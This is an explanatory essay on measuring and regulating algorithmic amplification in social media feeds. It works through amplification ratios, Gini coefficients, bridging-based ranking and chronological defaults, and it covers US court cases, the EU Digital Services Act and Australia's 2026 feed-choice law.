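Twitter's 2020 experiment found amplification ratios of 43% for Canada's Liberals and 167% for its Conservatives, but those percentages don't show how many people either party reached. Suppose, with invented starting figures, that the Liberals would have reached 200 users in a chronological feed and the Conservatives 100. With those ratios, the ranked feed would bring the Liberals to 286 users and the Conservatives to 267, so the Liberals would still reach more people.

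| | Reach in chronological feed | Amplification ratio | Reach in ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 200 | 43% | 286 |
| Conservatives | 100 | 167% | 267 |

Ranking treated the Liberals unfairly if fairness means equal amplification, but if it means equal exposure, ranking nearly removed an imbalance by shrinking the Liberals' lead from 100% to 7%. A system that amplified both parties by 43% would have amplified them equally but left the Liberals with twice the audience, 286 to 143.

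If the starting figures were swapped, the Liberals would go from 100 to 143 and the Conservatives from 200 to 534, and ranking would then fail both tests.

Someone concerned about harmful exposure would instead count the people who saw harmful content. If one in ten of the users each party reached saw a false claim in its tweets, and nobody saw both parties' tweets, ranking raised the number of people who saw a false claim from 30 to about 55. That is worse by this standard, however evenly ranking treated the parties.

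The choice between equal amplification and equal exposure depends on why the Liberals started with twice the reach, which the amplification ratios don't show. If twice as many people wanted to hear from the Liberals, ranking gave the Conservatives an audience out of proportion to the interest in them. If the Liberals just posted more often, or had gained followers from Twitter's earlier recommendations, the chronological feed was already tilted in their favour, and ranking may have corrected the tilt.

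### Measuring inequality without a second feed

Lum and Lazovich propose measuring directly how unequally a platform distributes exposure. This requires only records of who got how many impressions, without a counterfactual feed for comparison.

A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every author gets the same exposure and close to 1 if one of many authors gets all of it. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* gives a formula for it, which in simplified notation is:

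Gini coefficient = Σ [(2i − n − 1) × x] ÷ (n × Σx)

Here n is the number of authors, x is an author's exposure, and i is the author's place in a list that runs from the least exposure to the most. Suppose five authors get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 impressions. The formula multiplies these by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, which gives a total of 400. Dividing by 5 × 200 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40. In the Canadian example, treating each party as one author, the coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.02. (With only two authors it can't exceed 0.5.)

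*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* applied the measure to the accounts its participants followed. The coefficient was 0.72 for the tweets those accounts published and 0.83 for the tweets participants were shown in their timelines. The 10% of accounts shown most often got more than 70% of the impressions.

The figure of 0.83 describes the feed without comparing it to another. But the claim that ranking increased inequality requires comparing 0.83 with 0.72, so explaining what caused the inequality still requires a baseline.

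The measure also doesn't account for who gets the exposure. If the authors with 10 and 100 impressions swapped places, the coefficient would still be 0.40. It can improve while the gap between groups grows, as in this invented example with two authors in each group.

| | Group A's impressions | Group B's impressions | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 0 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 0.375 |
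| New ranking | 60 and 60 | 40 and 40 | 0.10 |

The new ranking spreads impressions far more evenly among the four authors, but the groups used to get equal totals and now group A gets 50% more than group B. Reducing inequality among individual authors can also reduce inequality between groups, according to *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a case study of Twitter. Still, a platform that cares about groups has to measure the two kinds of inequality separately.

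The Gini coefficient also doesn't account for what readers like. In the experiment behind *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, people voted for stories shown in different orders. Random order spread attention evenly, but votes were still unequal because some stories were more appealing. A fixed order made votes much more unequal by always drawing attention to the same stories. Some inequality therefore comes from readers' tastes and some from the order, and a single coefficient doesn't separate the two.

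Lum and Lazovich would therefore track readers' satisfaction alongside inequality in A/B tests. If a new ranking reduces inequality and leaves readers as satisfied as before, the choice is easy. If satisfaction also falls, the platform has to decide how much of it to give up for the reduction in inequality, which the two measurements don't determine.

### What readers say they want

One could also say that a platform fails to respect a user, and so wrongs her, when it shows her things she says she does not want, even if she clicks on them. Keller gives the best argument for this view. She writes that fast clicking and scrolling draw on the same impulses that make people stare at traffic accidents, and that many of us would choose differently if we could "consult our better selves". She would like people to be able to turn down political snark and turn up poetry or history podcasts. This approach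 is attractive because it supports a healthier feed on the grounds of user autonomy, without the government deciding what is good for users.

There is some evidence of the problem. Milli and colleagues found that users wanted the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed.

Lazar objects that platforms help form their users' preferences, so those preferences are a poor way to judge the platforms. This objection applies to survey answers as much as to clicks, because someone who has spent years with a feed full of angry posts may sincerely ask for more of them. Lazar also equates giving people what they want with ranking by engagement, which he thinks has already failed. This argument is weaker, because what people say they want can differ from what they engage with.

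The standard also does not count a feed of conspiracy theories as harmful if the user wants them. Counting any harm such a feed does to other people requires a different standard.

### Harm that satisfied users don't feel

When a politician attacks the other party and his supporters enjoy reading it, both he and they are content, but everyone else has to live with more hostile politics. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the incentive for divisive behaviour as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Surveys of how much users like their own feeds would miss this cost because it falls on other people.

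Lazar similarly argues that a well-informed person is still worse off if her fellow citizens are systematically deceived, because citizens have to hold the powerful to account and make decisions together.

Ovadya and Thorburn propose a remedy called bridging, which means increasing understanding and trust across divides. A ranking system can promote bridging by favouring posts that people on different sides approve of.

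| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Total approvals | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 66 | 10% |
| Post B | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60% |

Ranking by total approvals puts post A first, while ranking by the lower of the two rates puts post B first. Readers may approve of post B because they think it makes a fair case, even if they disagree with it. Ovadya and Thorburn cite X's Community Notes as a large-scale use of approval across divides.

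They are frank about the objections:

- People on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would score well.
- Destructive conflict has sometimes driven social change, so calming it could protect an unjust status quo.
- A system may end up promoting cat videos, which everyone likes and which do nothing for political debate.
- One study found an intervention that reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. Someone has to decide whether that is an improvement.

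Another criticism is that bridging tries to influence a whole population, perhaps without its agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that the same criticism could apply to any system that allocates attention, and that engagement-based ranking rarely gets as much scrutiny.

Because of externalities, a feed can satisfy its users and still do harm. This argument does not establish how large the harm is, and the experiments so far give only modest support for the remedy. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a ranking based on approval from both parties had no significant effect on its own on affective polarization.

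### Ranking as editorial choice

*First Amendment Governance* recounts that in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024, platforms claimed that state laws mandating certain moderation policies violated their freedom of expression. If ranking is a form of editing, unequal amplification is no more wrong in itself than a newspaper putting one story on the front page and another on page 12.

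Keller accepts that amplification has contributed to real damage, but she explains why the comparison between ranking and editing is persuasive. A ranking conveys an opinion, even if it is only "I predict that you'll like this". Similarly, someone who compiles an anthology of other people's essays is a kind of author. Keller also points out that under a ban on amplification, CNN and Fox News could still promote whatever messages they chose, but platforms could not.

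Keller's other objections concern the people whose posts a restriction would affect. A limit on how fast any post can spread would mostly affect breaking news, such as the video of George Floyd's death, and would favour people who already have large audiences, even though it appears to treat all posts alike. Keller also doubts that ranking is the root of the problem, because gullible people were already forwarding dubious political emails in the 1990s, without a ranking system.

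These are good reasons to be careful about restricting ranking, but they don't show that ranking is harmless. An editor may be free to print a misleading story and still do damage by printing it.

Lazar also questions whether a platform is much like an editor. He compares it to an authority that decides what language a community speaks and can change it at any time. Such an authority would share responsibility for how people treated one another. Promising not to interfere would not remove that responsibility, because the authority creates every version of the language. The analogy fits a dominant platform better than a small one that people can easily leave. Lazar and Keller could both be right, because she is mainly asking who may interfere with a platform's ranking, while he is asking how well the platform ranks.

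### Does chronological order deserve to be the default?

Calling a ranked feed a distortion suggests that people ought to have had the chronological feed. This view has some merit. Lazar grants that chronological order involves no judgement about which posts are better, and that in this respect it treats people more equally than a ranked feed. Chanel Contos, who founded the campaign group Teach Us Consent, appeals to autonomy instead. She told Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) that she wants users to have a "choice over whether they actually had a recommendation feed or not".

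Chronological order rewards frequent posting. If a user follows ten accounts that post once a day and one that posts ten times, half of her feed comes from that one account. Posting was also uneven in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, where the most active tenth of the accounts that participants followed wrote more than half of the tweets. This favours organisations with a social media team over people who can't post all day, such as nurses on long shifts.

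The user chose to follow the prolific account and can unfollow it, but following an account is not the same as asking for it to fill half the feed. A feed that showed each account's latest post once a day would also involve no judgement of content, and it would give all eleven accounts equal space. Neutrality about content therefore can't justify the prolific account's larger share.

Lazar has two other complaints about chronological feeds. They leave users with the tedious work of filtering, and a platform that uses one gives up the chance to direct many people's attention to the same abuse of power, so that they can find one another and respond. The strength of the second complaint depends on how much one trusts the platform to choose which abuse to highlight.

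Chronological order is easier to defend as an option for users than as a measure of how much exposure each author deserves. People can understand it, and many want it. In 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

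Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets this as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. That would support Lazar's claim that platforms shape their users' preferences. But people who like ranked feeds may simply spend more time on them. Age could also play a part. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If the heaviest users are mostly young, their preference may have little to do with how much they scroll. A poll taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

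Giving heavy users more weight because they spend longer on the feed would probably not change the overall result. If they were a fifth of the public and spent five times as long on social media as everyone else, weighting the 2026 answers by hours of use would still leave chronological feeds ahead, by about 42% to 34%.

People's poll answers about feeds in general may also differ from their reactions to actual posts. When Milli and colleagues asked users to rate individual tweets, users slightly preferred the ones selected by the ranking algorithm overall.

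Many people seem happy to have both chronological and algorithmic feeds. In another YouGov poll, 76% of Americans said it was a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically, and 48% said the same of ordering them by algorithm. Since those figures add up to 124%, at least 24% approved of both.

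## How the law treats ranking

A law against amplification in the counterfactual sense needs a baseline, because someone has to prove that fewer people would have seen a post under another system. Most laws and court rulings on ranking depend on facts that are easier to establish, such as whether a platform recommended a video or whether its app offers a second feed.

### Whose speech is a recommendation?

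People who sue a platform in the United States over its ranking face two obstacles. The first is Section 230, part of a 1996 law, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The second is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech and protects an editor's choice of what to print as well as an author's words.

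Platforms invoke Section 230 by arguing that posts are other people's speech, and the First Amendment by arguing that selecting those posts is their own speech. The two arguments are in tension, but they don't contradict each other. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter publishes someone else's words and also makes an editorial choice.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Court said the family had little or no valid claim regardless of Section 230, because of its decision the same day in *Twitter v. Taamneh*.

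In that case, relatives of a victim of an Istanbul nightclub attack accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding terrorism, partly by recommending Islamic State posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and the recommendation systems had treated the group's posts like any others. A high amplification ratio would not have helped the relatives' case, because extra reach alone doesn't show that the companies knowingly aided the attack.

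In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered First Amendment challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

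Few real feeds fall entirely on one side of that line. X's ranking predicts what each user will do, which looks like a response to behaviour, but X also filters posts by its own rules and lowers the scores of some.

Eight weeks later, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit applied *Moody* to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had shown her a video of it on her For You page. The court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. The court added that it might have ruled differently if she had searched for the video.

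The ruling has an obvious weakness, because Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts, and choosing what to print is part of publishing. If every such choice turned those posts into the platform's own speech, little of the law's protection would remain.

Other courts have taken the opposite view. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had radicalized the gunman. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging posts with an algorithm is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court ruled three to two against survivors of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo and relatives of victims. The majority thought the platforms would win even if recommendations were their own speech, because the First Amendment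 would protect that speech.

Plaintiffs and state legislatures have also tried to avoid the speech question by targeting conduct. A California law forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines this as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions that include posts from authors the user has asked to see. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block this part of the law as a whole, reasoning that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, objected to features such as endless scrolling more than to any particular post.

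None of these rulings required anyone to measure amplification. *Anderson* comes closest to the distribution sense of the word, since the ruling depended on TikTok having recommended the video to the girl.

### Proving that the recommendation caused the harm

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 usually still has to show that the platform's conduct caused the injury. The standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not". If that conduct is the recommendation, the court may have to ask whether the victim would have seen the post without it.

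An amplification ratio can help to answer this. Suppose a dangerous video reaches 150 people in the ranked feed and would have reached 100 in a chronological feed of the same size. Even if all 100 are among the 150, the other 50 saw it because of the ranking. If A is the ratio written as a fraction (0.5 for 50%), then:

share of viewers who saw the post because of ranking ≥ A ÷ (1 + A)

For this video, the share is at least a third. It is certain to exceed one half only when the ratio is above 100%. A lower ratio doesn't rule out causation, because ranking may have hidden the video from some of the 100 people while showing it to others. In that case, more than 50 of its viewers saw it because of the ranking.

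Evidence about the individual is much better than an average. A child who never searched for the video and follows none of the accounts that posted it would probably not have seen it in a feed limited to followed accounts, whatever the ratio. But the plaintiff still has to show that seeing the video led to the injury, which is far easier when a child copies a stunt than when a man commits murder after years of reading racist posts.

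### A bill that lists exempt orderings

The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act was introduced in the House of Representatives in 2020 and again in 2021. It would have removed large platforms' Section 230 immunity from lawsuits brought under certain civil rights or anti-terrorism laws over content that their algorithms had promoted or ranked.

The bill would have let the platform keep its immunity if a reasonable user could understand the ordering by looking at it, without reading the terms of service. It named sorting by date, alphabetically, at random, by number of views, by average user rating and by number of reviews.

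A court applying this bill would have needed to know only how the platform sorted the posts, which is an advantage over any test of amplification. But the list has odd consequences. A platform could keep its immunity while promoting whatever was already most popular, yet it would seem to lose it if it used a classifier to push suspected terrorist propaganda down an otherwise chronological feed, because no user could see why the posts were in that order.

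The bill would also have changed less than its title suggests, because it would have removed a defence without creating a new offence. Under it, the Gonzalez family could have got past Section 230 but would still have lost under the standard set in *Taamneh*.

The reach of a rival bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, depended on whether an algorithm used "information specific to an individual". Stray and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 article on amplification in court that this wording seems to cover even a chronological feed, because the platform has to know whom the user follows. If Congress had not meant to penalize platforms for using that information, judges would have had to create an exception.

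Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The closest recent successor is the Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025. It would require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable bodily injury or death, and would let injured people sue. This replaces a test based on the type of ordering with one based on carelessness and causation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

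### Explaining, assessing and offering another feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates ranking directly, mostly without addressing who is liable for a particular post. Three of the duties it imposes concern recommender systems.

Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria they use to recommend content and why some matter more than others. They must also describe any options users have for changing them. A regulator can check for both by reading the terms and conditions. The article does not require platforms to publish numerical weights, though X has done so.

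Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms, which must also give researchers access to data. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means automatically analysing personal data to predict things like someone's interests. This version does not have to be chronological or the default.

The same large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to children, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. Articles 34 and 35 mention recommender systems. To show a breach, the European Commission must establish that a company's assessment or remedies were inadequate. Fines can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

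The law doesn't require a baseline, but one is useful here as evidence. If a company's own A/B tests showed that an alternative ranking would halve children's exposure to videos about self-harm, the company would find it hard to argue that keeping the old ranking was reasonable.

The Commission has used the risk duties against X and TikTok. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system, and a year later it widened its investigation to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. Between those two steps, it fined X €120 million for breaching other duties. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok disputed the finding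 and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

National courts can also enforce the Act. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the apps kept returning users to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to find and to keep users' choice of feed after they closed the app. Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that the profiled feed had amplified anything.

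### A choice of default feed in Australia

Whether an app remembers a user's choice is also central to the law that Australia's parliament passed on 25 November 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, had set out the plan on 8 September in a media release, *My feed, My Way*. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. They could have personalized recommendations or opt out and see the "friends and creators they choose to follow". The choice is for people over 16, since Australia bars younger children from social media.

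The release doesn't mention chronological order, and it makes neither feed the default for people who haven't chosen. Some reports, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), nevertheless described the policy as a move to chronological defaults. Campaigners had asked for more than the release offered. They wanted chronological feeds of followed accounts by default, with recommendations only for users who opted in. Wells said that the algorithm would not be opt-in by default, according to Rintoul's *Social media laws*.

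The September draft of the bill did not directly address the feed choice, according to the law firm Mallesons. The government apparently intended to use a general power to make platforms provide "user empowerment tools". The law as passed lets the minister make rules specifying which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The minister has yet to make those rules, and the department has been consulting on them, so no platform has to change its feed yet.

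The choice is part of a broader Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to protect users from foreseeable serious harm. The Australian Government's consultation draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would start the duty 12 months after royal assent, and the minister has since announced a transition of the same length. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must also assess their risks in writing every year.

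Before introducing the bill in October, Wells dropped a power that would have let the minister define new kinds of harm, after critics said it could lead to political censorship (The Queenslander, 2026, *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers*). The government then needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and *Australia passes online safety law* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. The law also lets users sue platforms (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

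The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. These criticisms apply mainly to the duty of care. The feed choice doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are harmful, and a regulator could test it by choosing the feed of followed accounts and reopening the app the next day to see whether the choice was kept.

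If the rules lead people to switch to chronological feeds, Meta's 2020 experiment suggests that they will spend less time on the apps. It also suggests that on Facebook they will see a smaller share of uncivil posts but a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Neither that experiment nor the one on X gives much reason to expect their political attitudes to change within a few months.

The American bill defines an acceptable feed by whether users can understand the order of posts, the EU's Article 38 by what personal data the system uses, and the Australian plan by whose posts appear.

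| Feed | Keeps immunity under the US bill | Meets the EU's Article 38 | Matches the Australian opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Followed accounts, ranked by predicted engagement | No | No | Unclear |
| Most-viewed posts on the whole platform | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random posts from the whole platform | Yes | Yes | No |

The Australian entry for followed accounts ranked by engagement deserves the most attention. According to the release, users will be able to opt out of "personally recommended content", but a platform could argue that reordering posts from accounts the user follows is not recommending. If the rules allow this, an Australian who opted out would no longer see out-of-network posts, but her feed could still be ordered by what she is likely to react to.

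### Is amplification too vague for a statute?

Stray and colleagues argue that lawmakers should not use the word "amplification" at all. They imagine a judge who has full access to a platform's data and must decide whether the platform amplified a defamatory article.

The difficulty depends on which of the three meanings of "amplification" the judge adopts. If it means giving extra reach, she needs a baseline. Unless the platform kept a control group, someone must simulate the baseline feed, and she has to decide whether to trust the platform or an outsider to do it. The simulation must also predict how people would have posted and read under that feed. She then has to choose what to count (seeing a headline, opening the article or sharing it) and how much extra reach is too much. Stray and colleagues give an example threshold of 10% more people than under the baseline.

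For a broad category, such as the health misinformation covered by another US bill, somebody would also have to classify every post on the platform. Many of the researchers who could testify about such estimates work for platforms or collaborate closely with them, which may limit their independence.

If amplifying means showing, a judge can apply the law easily, but the law becomes very broad. A platform could be liable merely for failing to suppress a post, so forbidding it to amplify a kind of content would be close to making that content illegal. Fear of liability could also lead the platform to stop recommending accurate posts on the same subject, such as public health advice. If amplifying means showing users what they did not ask for, the judge has to work out what they wanted.

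Legislators could reply that laws are full of imprecise words, such as "reasonable", which courts make precise case by case. Stray and colleagues accept that legislators sometimes leave terms undefined on purpose, but they object that judges can fill such a gap only if they know what the legislators were trying to achieve, and with amplification they often can't tell. A court can use the facts of a case to decide what a reasonable driver would have done, but it can't use them to choose among three different meanings of "amplification". The objection is strong where speech is at stake, because a platform that can't tell what the law forbids will probably remove too much.

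Legislators could instead write a definition that names the content, the measure of reach, the baseline and the threshold. Stray and colleagues themselves regard the amplification ratio from Twitter's experiment as a reasonable definition for Twitter. A statute could require each large platform to keep a random 1% of users on a specified feed, so the ratio could be calculated from records instead of a simulation. A definition this specific would answer the objection about vagueness, but not the doubts about whether a chronological baseline is fair or suits a platform like YouTube.

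A third reply, from the EU, is to use the word where its exact meaning matters little. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to analyse how the "amplification" of illegal content affects the risks on their services, but the Act doesn't define the term. A company can comply by examining extra reach, total reach or both. This vagueness would be much harder to defend in a law that made companies pay damages whenever they amplified something. Stray and colleagues, who wrote before the EU adopted the final text, make a more convincing case against liability for amplification than against a duty to study it.

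### Rules that avoid the word

Stray and colleagues recommend that lawmakers say directly what they want to achieve. If the aim is to give users more control, a law can require a chronological option, let users choose ranking software made by other companies, or let them decide how a platform uses their personal data. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for a children's safety package that included a rule of this kind. The rule would have required platforms to offer a feed that used no personal data except what the user had deliberately provided for that purpose. The House never voted on the package.

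To slow the spread of viral posts, a law can require "circuit breakers", which make a post harder to share or trigger an extra review once it passes a set number of views or shares. A regulator could verify compliance from a platform's logs, without estimating how far the post would have spread otherwise. Applying the rule to all posts avoids having to define misinformation, but also slows urgent news. Limiting it to particular subjects would spare urgent news but require classifying posts. Stray and colleagues also mention a more unusual idea, making people who spread harmful content to large audiences liable for what their followers do. Disputes about causation would then concern the user's role rather than the platform's.

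Transparency rules require the least proof, since a regulator only has to show that a company withheld something it had to disclose. Australia's September draft would let the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, order a company to report on the features of its service that increase the risk of harm. Each report would cover between 6 and 24 months and could include, if the Commissioner asks for them, the results of the company's own tests comparing one ranking with another.
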